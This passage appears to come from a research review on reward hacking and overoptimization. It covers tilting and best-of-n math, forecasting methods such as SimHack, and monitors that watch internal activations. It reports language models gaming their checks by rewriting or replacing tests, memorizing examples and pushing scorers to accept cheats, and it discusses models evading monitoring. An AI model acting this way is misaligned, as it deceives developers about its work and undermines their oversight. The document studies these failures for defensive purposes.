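Doubling n, however, could change the average of G by up to D/2, because the highest-scoring answer is in the new half with probability one half. The average can therefore change smoothly from one sample to the next and still fall steeply over a few doublings. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found several shapes of best-of-n curve, depending on the proxy and its training data. In some cases the true reward declined from the start, while in others it fell or stayed flat over low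 and middle values of n and then rose suddenly.

Exponential tilting also changes averages smoothly. In the threshold example, where outcomes above 5 lose 20 points, the average of G has no jump at any λ, because tilting only gradually moves probability past the threshold. But a smooth change can still be fast. Consider an exploit that makes up a share ε of the reference answers and scores Δ points more than all the others, which have equal scores. After tilting, its share is

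ε · exp(λΔ) / (1 − ε + ε · exp(λΔ))

An exploit's share of answers rises from 10% to 90% as λ increases by 4.4/Δ, however rare the exploit was at first. With Δ = 5 and an exploit initially found in one answer in 1,000, this happens between λ = 0.94 and λ = 1.82. An exploit that starts at one in a million still accounts for only 0.015% of answers at λ = 1, and its share rises from 10% to 90% between λ = 2.3 and λ = 3.2. The increase in λ is the same in both cases, but for the rarer exploit it is smaller relative to the λ already reached.

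Averaging over prompts may have smoothed Gao and colleagues' curves. But it would do little to smooth the rise of an exploit that works on every prompt, such as editing the tests that grade a program.

An agent that always follows the highest-scoring policy it can find changes even more abruptly, because it switches completely once a new strategy scores slightly higher, rather than mixing strategies in proportion to their scores. The loss in true reward can be far larger than the gain in the proxy. In the merging example, the agent merges if traffic would move at 19.1 metres per second afterwards, but stops on the ramp if it would move at 19.0.

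The studies' different setups largely explain their different findings. Gao and colleagues averaged over many prompts as one language model drifted from its starting point. Pan and colleagues compared separately trained agents of different sizes, each of which could settle on a single strategy for the whole task.

Averaging over training runs can also hide jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers, using hundreds of random seeds, and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many model sizes, some runs succeeded and others failed, with few in between. As models got larger, average accuracy rose fairly smoothly because more runs succeeded, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

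The study is about gaining an ability, but losses in true reward could follow the same pattern. If 10% of runs collapsed at one optimization strength and 20% at the next, the average true reward would decline smoothly, but a developer who trained only one model would see either no collapse or a complete one. Zhao and colleagues also found that the split between successful and failed runs can appear suddenly. In one series of models, no run succeeded until the models had three layers.

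### Does sharpness depend on the axis and the metric?

One objection is that a decline only looks abrupt because of how researchers plot it. In the threshold example, the average of G falls from 2.5 to −5 as λ goes from 3 to 5, which looks abrupt. Over the same range, the KL divergence rises from 4.5 to 12.5 nats. Best-of-n would need about 245 samples to reach the lower divergence and 730,000 to reach the higher one, so the same decline would look gradual if plotted against the number of samples.

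The horizontal axis in Karwowski and colleagues' plots has a similar effect. They measure optimization pressure as exp(−α), where a smaller α means stronger optimization and 1/α corresponds to λ. On that axis, the interval from 0.80 to 0.99 covers values of 1/α from 4.5 to 99.5. A decline spread over that whole range would look like a sudden drop at the right-hand edge.

However, rescaling the axis can't remove a peak or a discontinuity, or turn a fall into a rise. In practice, the axis that matters is the one along which developers increase optimization, and whether a decline is abrupt depends on the size of their steps. A decline within one doubling of model size is gradual for a team that tests ten sizes within that doubling, but abrupt for a team that makes each new model ten times larger.

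The other part of the objection concerns the metric. Emergent abilities are skills that seem to appear suddenly in larger language models. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, as *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts. They found mostly smooth improvement with continuous metrics, but accepted that some discontinuities might be real.

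*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how a threshold can make a gradual change look abrupt. If an underlying score Z changes gradually and a test counts only scores above τ, the test measures P(Z > τ), which can change much faster than Z. Exact-match scoring has a similar effect. If a model gets each word of a 20-word answer right 80% of the time, independently, it gets the whole answer right about 1% of the time, compared with 36% at 95% per word. A modest drop in per-word accuracy would therefore look like a collapse. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) adds that such curves look even more abrupt when researchers measure only a few points on them.

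Some jumps in performance remain even when the metric is continuous. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested language models on multiple-choice questions and replaced accuracy with two continuous measures, including the probability a model assigns to the correct answer. Performance still began to improve only when pre-training loss fell below a certain level.

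Zhao and colleagues also found two groups of runs under continuous metrics. In one experiment, they reset part of a small language model 80 times and retrained it on a mix of news and exam questions. The two groups were statistically clear even when they measured loss instead of accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a research review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all.

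The objection that an abrupt decline is an artifact of the metric applies only weakly to Pan and colleagues' traffic experiment, because its reward depends on continuous quantities such as commute time. The gaps between the network sizes they tested are a bigger weakness, since testing more sizes might show a steep slope in the true reward instead of a jump. Even then, stopping on the ramp would still be more than a slight variation on merging.

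### Training curves from 2026

A metric can also hide a collapse, as in the legal reasoning experiment in *Better Call Reward*. Its proxy counted citations, legal terms and length, and ignored whether the answer was right. During training the proxy rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero, so the two diverged from the start. But the true reward gave 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer, so it could stay near zero either because right and wrong answers balanced out or because the model stopped answering.

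On a separate set of 320 questions, the model was right 50% of the time before training, wrong 40% of the time and gave no usable answer to the rest, for a true reward of 0.10. After training it was right 7% of the time and wrong 4% of the time, for a true reward of about 0.03. Accuracy collapsed, but the true reward fell by only about 0.07 because wrong answers became rare too.

The experiment is a poor test of late failure because its proxy never measured correctness. It also used only one random seed. The cause is uncertain, since the token limit may have cut off the model's verdict. The proxy rewarded answers longer than the 256-token limit, and the model had to give its verdict at the end.

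Other recent curves show the true reward rising before it falls. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained language models against a judge that scored answers using a fixed list of criteria, and used a stronger judge to check the results every 20 steps. On one set of research questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak. Exploitation also grew during training in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which used medical and scientific questions.

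It can be hard to tell when a decline began. *What Broke & Why* (2026) dates the split between reward and accuracy to step 1,302 in an agent trained to search for information and cite its sources. Yet the share of exactly correct answers had already fallen from 26.8% to 19.9% by step 1,000.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) reports a faster decline in a 14-billion-parameter model trained on programming problems. The proxy was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test suite with three loopholes, one of which let the model return an object that counts as equal to any correct answer. The proxy pass rate climbed to 0.86. The pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100, then fell to 0.12, and the share of hacked solutions rose to about 0.65 over the last sixty steps. The change was quick, but it had an intermediate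 stage before hacking became dominant, in which more programs passed the proxy tests but only some of the complete ones.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found that a model's starting point can determine whether it hacks at all. Their models had to reach a target number using arithmetic, but could also cheat by rewriting the problem or the test that checked the answer. Only two of eight ordinary models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 worked examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Most of the larger models almost never cheated at first but learned to within 100 steps, and two of them ended up cheating more than 96% of the time. One 8-billion-parameter model hardly cheated.

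In further tests on three smaller models, a higher share of cheating examples generally led to earlier cheating, as expected from the tilting example. Khalifa and colleagues smoothed their published curves with a rolling average, which would spread any sudden change over several steps.

Hacking can also fade before it takes over. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), two small language models worked on programming problems whose tests they could alter. For about the first 10 steps, they tried to rewrite the tests and failed. They then mostly tried to solve the problems properly until about step 25, when they found a way to replace the tests with code that always passed, and hacking became dominant. Both models followed this pattern with all five random seeds. Tracking hacking attempts only to step 20 would have suggested that the problem was going away.

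## Whether measurements at low strength can forecast failure at high strength

A smooth curve helps a developer only if its later part can be predicted from its early part. In the threshold example, where the proxy overrates every outcome above 5 by 20 points, the average of G changes so smoothly with λ that its exact values over a short interval determine the rest of the curve. But real measurements have errors, and at λ = 1 a team would need to judge roughly 10 million outcomes to detect the threshold from the average alone.

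An abrupt change, on the other hand, can be easy to forecast. Under exponential tilting, the exploit that starts at one reference answer in 1,000 and scores 5 points more than all the others reaches half of all answers at λ = log(999)/5, or about 1.38. Anyone who has seen the exploit and knows its share and score can calculate this before optimizing.

### Reweighting outcomes already in hand

The most direct forecast uses importance sampling on outcomes the team has already drawn from the reference distribution. People judge G for each outcome, and the team averages these judgments, weighting each by exp(λM). The result estimates the average G that tilting at strength λ would produce.

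Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, calculate that estimating averages under a tilted distribution from reference samples takes about e^K samples, where K is the KL divergence of the tilted distribution from the reference. K is the average of log ρ over tilted outcomes, where ρ is the factor by which tilting multiplies an outcome's probability. A typical tilted outcome is therefore about e^K times likelier under the tilted distribution than under the reference. A reference sample much smaller than e^K will probably contain few of the outcomes that make up most of the tilted distribution.

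More exactly, they prove that with n = e^(K + t) samples

average error ≤ ‖G‖ · ( e^(−t/4) + 2 · √P( log ρ > K + t/2 ) )

where ‖G‖ is the root-mean-square of G, and both ‖G‖ and the probability P refer to the tilted distribution. With only e^(K − t) samples, reweighting usually fails even if G equals 1 for every outcome. The weights should average 1, but in the sample they average much less. This is a worst case, so some true objectives need fewer samples.

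In the threshold example, K is λ²/2, so e^K is about 90 samples at λ = 3 and 270,000 at λ = 5. The more traditional estimate, based on the variance of the weights, would be about 8,100 and 72 billion. Chatterjee and Diaconis note that sample sizes based on the variance are often far larger than good performance requires.

Yet e^K samples would not find the threshold. The rule works well when log ρ stays close to K for nearly all tilted outcomes, as it does in many large systems. Here log ρ has a standard deviation of λ, so at λ = 5 about one outcome in six has a ρ above 40 million. Chatterjee and Diaconis have a separate result for rare events, which replaces the tilted distribution with the part of it that lies inside the event. Applied to outcomes above 5, it gives much larger numbers:

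| λ | e^K | Chance that e^K reference samples include a failure | Reference samples needed to estimate the failure rate | True average of G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90 | 0.003% | 4.9 million | 2.5 |
| 4 | 3,000 | 0.09% | 8.4 million | 0.8 |
| 5 | 270,000 | 7% | 29 million | −5.0 |

At λ = 5, half of all outcomes are failures, but a team's 270,000 reference samples would probably contain no failures. Reweighting those samples would then give an average of around 4, when the true average is −5.

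Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, find the exact condition for reweighting to work in the limit. The sample size has to be far larger than ρ for nearly every outcome that matters, and an average of log ρ can be small even when some values of ρ are large. Suppose tilting has raised an exploit from one answer in a million to half of all answers. K is only 6.2 nats, so e^K is about 500. But the exploit is now 500,000 times likelier, so the team needs well over 500,000 reference answers.

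The team can't rely on the estimated variance to tell whether its sample is too small. A common check estimates the variance of the result from the same sample and accepts the result once that estimate is small. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the result will probably pass this check by a sample size that depends only on the chosen tolerance, however far apart the two distributions are. They suggest measuring the share of the total weight that belongs to the single heaviest outcome instead. A large share means that the sample is too small.

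They also give a case, much like the exploit above, where their check fails. All the ordinary outcomes have the same weight, and one outcome in N accounts for half of the target distribution. Until that outcome appears in the sample, all the observed weights are equal, so the check passes.

### How large a step can be

A forecast needs far fewer samples if they are drawn at a nearby strength. For the tilted normal distributions in the threshold example, the KL divergence between strengths λ₁ and λ₂ is (λ₂ − λ₁)²/2, so a single jump from 0 to 5 covers 12.5 nats, while each unit step covers only 0.5. Estimating the failure rate at λ = 3 takes about 4.9 million samples from the reference distribution but only about 780 samples drawn at λ = 2.

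Smaller steps also give a team more chances to see a failure before it becomes common. How small the steps have to be depends on how quickly the failure grows. Return to an exploit that scores Δ points above all other answers, and suppose that the team judges m answers at each strength:

1. The team has a 95% chance of seeing the exploit at least once when its share reaches about 3/m.
2. The log-odds of the exploit at that point are about −log(m/3).
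3. The exploit makes up half of all answers when its log-odds reach 0.
4. Its log-odds rise by Δ for each unit of λ, so the warning period has a width of about log(m/3)/Δ.

With m = 1,000 and Δ = 5, the exploit becomes visible about 1.16 units of λ before it takes over. The width of this warning period, like the speed of the takeover, doesn't depend on how rare the exploit was at first.

Suppose the exploit starts at one answer in a million. At λ = 1, the team has about a 14% chance of finding it among 1,000 answers. If the team then raises λ directly to 3, 77% of answers use the exploit. If it instead raises λ in steps of 0.5, about 2% of answers use the exploit at λ = 2, or some 20 in 1,000.

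Judging ten times as many answers lengthens the warning period by only 2.3/Δ, which is 0.46 when Δ is 5. The period is inversely proportional to Δ, so an exploit that earns more proxy reward shortens it, to 0.29 when Δ is 20. Taking smaller steps is therefore usually a better use of effort than judging many more answers at each one.

The calculation assumes that people recognize the exploit when they see it and that optimization behaves like tilting, but reinforcement learning can move faster than tilting does. Most of the larger models in *Countdown-Code* went from almost never cheating to cheating regularly within 100 training steps, so a team testing every 200 steps could have missed the whole change.

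Some failures give no advance warning, however small the steps in optimization strength. An agent that switches completely once a new strategy scores slightly higher, like the cars that stop on the ramp, may show no trace of that strategy beforehand. Pan and colleagues write that phase transitions occur with little warning, and conclude that extrapolating visible trends won't catch every case of reward hacking. A team that tests each new agent before deploying it can still detect the failure when it first appears, which is enough if the test itself is harmless, but this doesn't help the team predict which agent will fail.

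### Forecasting the gain from the amount of preference data

A developer might also want to know how much improvement a given set of preference data can support. The ceiling that Aouad and colleagues prove scales roughly as

√( min( log m, K ) )

where m is now the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. As before, rewards are independent and normally distributed, here with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a share p of the responses suits any given prompt. The proof bounds the gain in two ways, and the lower bound applies.

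The bound from the KL budget compares the optimized policy with one that chooses without any information about rewards. For the uninformed policy, the reward R of the chosen response satisfies

average of exp( t(R − μ) ) ≤ exp( t²σ²/2 )

for every positive t. A standard inequality relates averages under two distributions. The average of any function f under one is at most their KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the other. Setting f = t(R − μ) gives

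gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The data limit the policy's gain because m comparisons involve at most 2m responses, of which an average of 2pm suit the prompt. Choosing a response outside the data gains nothing on average, so the policy can do no better than choose the response with the highest reward among those in the data. The highest of N independent normal rewards exceeds the mean by about σ√(2 log N), and the same method as before gives an exact ceiling of σ√(2 log(1 + 2pm)).

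Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to the ceiling. They use the m comparisons to compare every pair among about √(2m) responses, which yields a full ranking. The policy then draws a random subset of about e^K suitable responses and picks the highest-ranked one. For large budgets this comes within a factor of √2 of the ceiling. If the labels are noisy, ranking responses by how many comparisons they win works nearly as well.

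For a dataset the size of WebGPT, the ceiling stops rising at a KL budget of 10.6 nats if every response suits every prompt, but at 3.7 nats if only one in 1,000 responses suits a given prompt. Nobody has measured this fraction, p, for real prompts, so developers can't yet get a usable number from the formula.

The experiment tested how the gain depends on m:

1. A 4-billion-parameter language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations.
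2. A 70-billion-parameter gold model compared the responses in 300 pairs per prompt.
3. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. Larger datasets covered more prompts, always with 300 comparisons each.
4. They ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with n up to 8,192, or about 8 nats, and recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy reached at any n. They also repeated the test with exponential tilting.

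For the smallest proxy with best-of-n and noise-free labels, √(log m) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, log m explained 99.0%, √m explained 80%, and m explained 57%. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, log m explained 95.4% and √(log m) explained 95.1%. The difference between log m and √(log m) was not statistically significant in either case. With noise-free labels, √(log m) fitted the two larger proxies significantly better than log m did.

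The two formulas fit almost equally well, but they are so similar that the choice between them makes little difference to the forecast. If both fit the gains at 600 and at 300,000 comparisons exactly, their predictions for the improvement since 600 comparisons would differ by only 14% at 300 million comparisons, a thousand times beyond the data. The larger uncertainty is whether either formula holds that far. Each fit used all ten available dataset sizes, so the percentages measure how well the formula describes those data, not how well it predicts new data.

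These results concern the height of the peak. Aouad and colleagues found each peak by checking the gold reward at every n, which a developer without a gold reward couldn't do. Their theory also has no mechanism for a decline, because the proxy in their construction equals the average reward given the data. They warn that a KL budget above about log(pm) risks overoptimization, but they base this on earlier experiments with imperfect proxies, and the theorem does not imply it.

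### Forecasting when a known loophole takes over

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) forecasts when reward hacking will begin to dominate in language models trained on programming problems. It defines this onset as the first training step at which at least half of the model's sampled answers are hacks. The dataset covers 325 training runs, 33 training recipes and more than 19 million answers. A recipe consists of the starting model, the choice and order of the prompts, and settings such as the learning rate.

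Each environment had one deliberate loophole. In one, the prompt mentioned a test function without showing it, and a model could earn full reward by writing its own version of the test that its code would pass. In the other, passing the few examples in the problem statement earned full reward, so a model could memorize their answers. The researchers used a hidden set of correct tests to label every answer as correct, a hack or something else.

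Deng and colleagues found that models that hack more often before training don't reliably reach the onset sooner. One model with a higher initial rate took substantially longer. Even with the same starting model, the onset moved when they changed the order of the prompts, the learning rate or the number of answers per prompt. It tended to come earlier when they sampled more answers, probably because training then finds a rare hack sooner.

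Their simulator, SimHack, follows only the frequency of each kind of answer and leaves out the language model's weights. It works as follows:

1. Sample answers from the untrained model to estimate how often it gives each kind of answer to each prompt.
2. Follow the recipe to choose the prompts for the next training step, and draw simulated answers at the current frequencies.
3. Update the frequencies for every prompt. An answer counts for more if its reward is high compared with other answers to the same prompt, and a hack on one prompt can make hacks on other prompts likelier.
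4. Repeat to the end of training, and run the whole simulation 100 times to get a range of onset times.

The update works on the log-odds of correct answers and of hacks, compared with all other answers. If z is the change in one of these log-odds since training began, then, leaving out a smoothing term,

new z = (1 + ηa) · z + ηb

where η follows the learning rate, and a and b depend on the answers in the current batch. In exponential tilting, the log-odds of an exploit grow at a fixed rate. Here the rate depends on what the model happens to sample, which helps to explain why runs of the same recipe can differ.

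Deng and colleagues estimated the unknown coefficients from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then predicted the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight other recipes. They compared SimHack with the more compute-intensive approach of training the larger model five times on the target recipe and using those runs to predict five more.

| | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
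| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation with the observed order of recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |

Both methods had an error of exactly zero for one recipe with a low learning rate, probably because the researchers assign the last training step to any run that never reaches the onset. Without that recipe, SimHack's average error is 12.9%.

Deng and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose prompt orders that delay hacking. They simulated various orders and then trained real models on four that looked promising. On average, hacking began 96.6% later than with four ordinary orders, one of which was random. Starting with easy prompts led to earlier hacking than many alternatives, possibly because it groups the hard prompts late in training, when few correct answers compete with the hacks.

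This is the best evidence so far that developers can forecast an abrupt failure, but it concerns loopholes that the researchers had built and could detect. The simulator learned from runs in which hacking had already taken over, and the new recipes drew on the same pool of prompts. All eight recipes in the main test used the same loophole as the ten reference runs. If a loophole appeared only in the larger model, the simulator would have no reference runs to learn from and no category for it.

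Ranking known failures by how often they occur early in training can miss the one that matters most later. In the environment where models could memorize the examples, most of the answers that passed only the examples were ordinary wrong solutions. Blatant memorization was much rarer at first, but it came to dominate training.

### Signals other than the true objective

Measuring the true objective at every step is often impractical, so researchers have looked for warning signs that are easier to measure. Pan and colleagues used the phase transitions they had found to build a test for such signs. A detector receives one trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable, and must classify another policy as acceptable or problematic without seeing its true reward. One of the researchers labelled the policies by their true reward and left out ambiguous cases.

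Their detectors run the unknown policy and regularly compare its choice of action with the trusted policy's in the same situation. They measure the difference with either the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence, or the Hellinger distance, then take either the mean over the run or the range from smallest to largest. The percentages below are the chance that a detector scores a random problematic policy higher than a random acceptable one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

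| Task | Acceptable policies | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 3 | 7 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the merge | 7 | 9 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, speed instead of commute | 16 | 7 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 3 | 9 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
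| COVID, political cost ignored | 7 | 6 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, so a developer facing a new failure wouldn't know which one to trust. The mean distances did little better than guessing on the best-known phase transition, in which cars stop on the ramp. The samples are also small. With 3 acceptable and 7 problematic policies, there are only 21 pairs to rank, so ranking one pair differently changes the score by almost 5 percentage points.

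Distance from a trusted policy is an ambiguous signal, because a policy much better than the trusted one will also act differently. These detectors also examine a policy that already exists, so they could stop a team from deploying a bad policy, but they couldn't predict from small networks that a larger one would go wrong.

Pan and colleagues hoped that interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally, would reveal new behaviour before it dominates. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) tried something similar in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, using three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one version of each model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking. They then trained a classifier to tell the two apart by their activations, the intermediate values a network computes as it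 writes each token.

They tested the classifier on unseen versions whose training data contained 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking examples. The average score rose fairly steadily with the share of hacking examples for Llama and Falcon, but levelled off at the higher shares for Qwen. They also compared the classifier's verdicts with those of GPT-4o, which read the finished answers. For the versions trained on 5% hacking examples, agreement ranged from 0.76 to 0.91 on the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed hacks and false alarms.

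Wilhelm and colleagues describe activations as an earlier signal than the output, meaning earlier within a single answer. When the models reasoned before answering, Llama's scores were highest near the start of the reasoning, while Qwen's rose towards the end. A monitor could therefore sometimes interrupt an answer before the model finishes it. A forecast would need activations to change at a lower optimization strength than behaviour does, which the study did not test.

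The results for 5% hacking data are encouraging, since the classifier detected hacking in models with little exposure to it. But the classifier had learned from a model trained entirely on hacks, so the researchers needed many examples of the failure before they could look for it. They also used only one collection of hacking examples and treated another language model's verdicts as ground truth.

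### Failures that leave evidence in advance

The successful forecasts all concern failures that were already happening at a measurable rate. When Gao and colleagues predicted best-of-60,000 results from n ≤ 1,000, the proxy's errors were already reducing the gains at those lower values. Deng and colleagues had complete records of smaller models learning to hack. Both groups also had labels for the true outcome, from a gold model or hidden tests, without which they would have seen only steady progress in the proxy score.

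If a failure hasn't appeared, the data give only an upper limit on how common it is. After 1,000 judged answers without a failure, a team can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.3%, provided the judges would have recognized one. The actual rate could be one in 10,000 or one in 100 million. If the failure is an exploit that scores 5 points above everything else, tilting would make it half of all answers at λ = 1.8 if its initial rate is one in 10,000, and at λ = 3.7 if it is one in 100 million.

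SimHack has the same problem with its starting values. If the untrained model never hacks in the initial sample, the log-odds of hacking would be minus infinity, so Deng and colleagues substitute a small positive probability. The predicted onset of a hack that nobody has observed would then depend partly on that substitute.

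## Whether more capable models add optimization that current measures miss

A forecast that extends a curve to stronger optimization assumes that optimization strength is a single quantity. If it is, two systems with the same optimization strength should score about the same on the true objective, regardless of how they were optimized. But developers add optimization in several ways at once, by training for longer, sampling more answers, changing algorithms and starting from more capable models. Probably no current measure puts all of these on one scale.

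### Comparing methods by KL divergence

Gao and colleagues optimized against the same proxies with best-of-n and with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence to produce the same rise in gold reward and the same later fall. One reason may be that drift accumulates over its training steps, including changes unrelated to the score.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" concludes that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods. It still gave clean trends within each method, so this problem does not undermine the paper's fitted laws. It does matter when a team applies a safety limit learned from one method to another. On these results, a limit learned from reinforcement learning would allow too much optimization with best-of-n, and a limit learned from best-of-n would probably stop reinforcement learning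 too early.

Optimization could also be measured by the proxy score, which the optimizer directly raises. Plotted against the proxy score, the gold rewards from the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between proxy and gold and reached a higher peak. But runs with and without a KL penalty had the same gold reward at the same KL divergence, even though the penalized runs had higher proxy scores. Gold reward therefore tracks KL divergence consistently across penalties and tracks the proxy score roughly consistently across methods, but neither measure works for both comparisons. Gao and colleagues warn that the result about penalties may depend on their training settings.

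### How a small KL divergence can hide a large change

KL divergence counts every change in what a model writes, including changes that don't matter to anyone. For a whole answer, it is the sum of the average divergences at each token. If a model's wording drifts by 0.01 nats per token, the total for a 1,000-token answer is 10 nats, possibly with no effect on quality.

A single important decision can cost much less. Suppose the reference model behaves in some way with probability p, and the optimized model does so with probability q. The KL divergence must be at least

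q · log( q/p ) + (1 − q) · log( (1 − q)/(1 − p) )

and it equals this if nothing else about the answers changes.

| Share of answers before | Share after | Times likelier | Least KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 2 | 0.69 |
| 1% | 50% | 50 | 1.61 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 50 | 0.15 |
| 0.0001% | 1% | 10,000 | 0.08 |

The last two changes produce less KL divergence than best-of-2, which produces 0.19 nats. Going from one answer in a million to one in a hundred matters a great deal if the behaviour is deleting someone's files.

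Averaging divergence over prompts can also hide a large change on a few of them. A model that moves by 10 nats on one prompt in 1,000, and not at all on the others, has an average divergence of 0.01 nats. Gao and colleagues make the general point that a very small but well-targeted change could substantially alter behaviour within a small KL budget. A real example is the legal reasoning model in *Better Call Reward*, which lost much of its accuracy before it had moved 0.01 nats.

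### Two policy sizes

To test whether a larger language model exploits a flawed proxy sooner, Gao and colleagues optimized models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. Contrary to their expectations, the gold reward of both models peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same. The larger model started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization. A 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results.

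The larger model also drifted less from its starting point, with a lower KL divergence after the same number of training steps. Gao and colleagues suggest that optimizing with a KL penalty resembles updating a prior, where the starting model is the prior and the reward is the evidence. On that view, a larger model may be a better prior over the answers people would write, without applying extra optimization pressure to the proxy.

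This is the most direct evidence that capability adds nothing to what KL divergence already measures, but it comes from only two model sizes, one five times the other, which Gao and colleagues list as a limitation. Both models also wrote single answers to instructions, with no tests to edit and no tools to use. Pan and colleagues saw true reward fall suddenly when they enlarged their agents' networks, so size can matter elsewhere, at least for agents trained from scratch.

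### Outcomes that a weaker model practically never produces

KL divergence measures distance from a model's own starting point, and a more capable model has a different starting point. For example, an exploit might require ten steps to all succeed, each independently of the others. A weak model that gets each step right 12.6% of the time completes the exploit about once in a billion attempts. A model that is five times as likely to get each step right, at 63%, completes it about once in 100 attempts, or nearly ten million times as often.

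Now suppose the exploit outscores everything else, so best-of-n selects it whenever it appears. At n = 60,000, or 10 nats, the weak model has a 0.006% chance of producing it. The capable model has a 63% chance at n = 100, or 3.6 nats. A team that tested the weak model up to 10 nats would learn almost nothing about this failure, and the capable model would reach it well within the range that looked safe.

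Unfamiliar outcomes aren't always bad. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems surprising their developers, including the Go program AlphaGo's 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's Move 37 broke a convention that players learn young. Some players thought the operator had made a mistake, but the move helped AlphaGo win the game. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, rediscovered the standard human corner sequences, then dropped some of them in favour of its own. Someone who watched only the earlier part of that training would have seen the program move closer to human practice.

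The rules of Go define winning exactly, so these programs were not optimizing a flawed proxy. A reward model trained on players' opinions of moves would have had to extrapolate to judge Move 37, and might well have scored it low. Dharna and colleagues argue that the same optimization produces both discoveries and exploits, and that large models trained on internet data can "supercharge" existing failures. But they chose the accounts for being surprising, so we can't tell from the collection how common discoveries or exploits are.

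### Manipulation and understanding

The argument that more capable models bring a new regime is that they could manipulate the proxy deliberately. A weak optimizer finds a proxy's mistakes by chance, so those mistakes show up in ordinary samples. A model that understands how it is scored could work out which bad answers the scorer would accept, including answers unlike anything in the samples. It might also recognize a test and behave well only during the test. The model would then also be optimizing to pass the designer's check on the true objective, so agreement between the proxy and that objective across the training range would be much weaker evidence that the proxy is reliable.

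The models that Gao and colleagues used were too weak for this, but newer systems have moved closer. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) summarizes the August 2026 report on the Hugging Face hacking incident by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Greenblatt says the OpenAI agents involved spent a long time trying to get an evaluation's scorer to accept cheats. In IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety says that training may inadvertently teach models to evade monitoring, and that this problem was mainly theoretical until recently.

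One counterargument is that capability also helps a model understand and carry out the intended task. Exponential tilting makes an exploit more likely relative to an honest solution only if the exploit scores higher. If both get full marks, their relative odds stay the same. Suppose a weak model writes a working program once in 1,000 attempts and one that merely fools the tests once in 100. About 91% of its passing programs are then fakes. If a stronger model writes working programs in half its attempts and fakes in a tenth, it fools the tests ten times as often, but only about 17% of its passing programs are fakes.

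This reply holds only if honest work can earn the top score. If the exploit scores higher, because the honest solution fails some tests or the score has no maximum, a large enough λ favours the exploit whatever the starting odds. Whether capability helps or hurts overall therefore depends partly on how quickly each kind of skill improves, which is an empirical question, and partly on how the proxy is built.

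### Hidden tests for coding agents

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, published in May, offer evidence for the reply. They gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Each task works as follows:

1. The agent receives a written specification, some starter code and a set of visible tests. Most of the visible tests check one feature at a time.
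2. The agent writes code, runs the visible tests and revises, while a search procedure decides which versions to develop further.
3. The researchers run the finished program on hidden tests, which combine the same features. The specification already requires every combination tested.
4. They subtract the share of hidden tests passed from the share of visible tests passed. A program that meets the specification should have a gap of zero.

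In about 2,000 runs, every model came close to passing all the visible tests. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, had smaller average gaps, but no model's average gap was zero. With Claude Opus 4.6, one of the leading models of early 2026, the gaps were still roughly 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on the search procedure.

The 90th percentile of the gap grew with task size, by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation, so some short tasks had large gaps and some long ones had small gaps.

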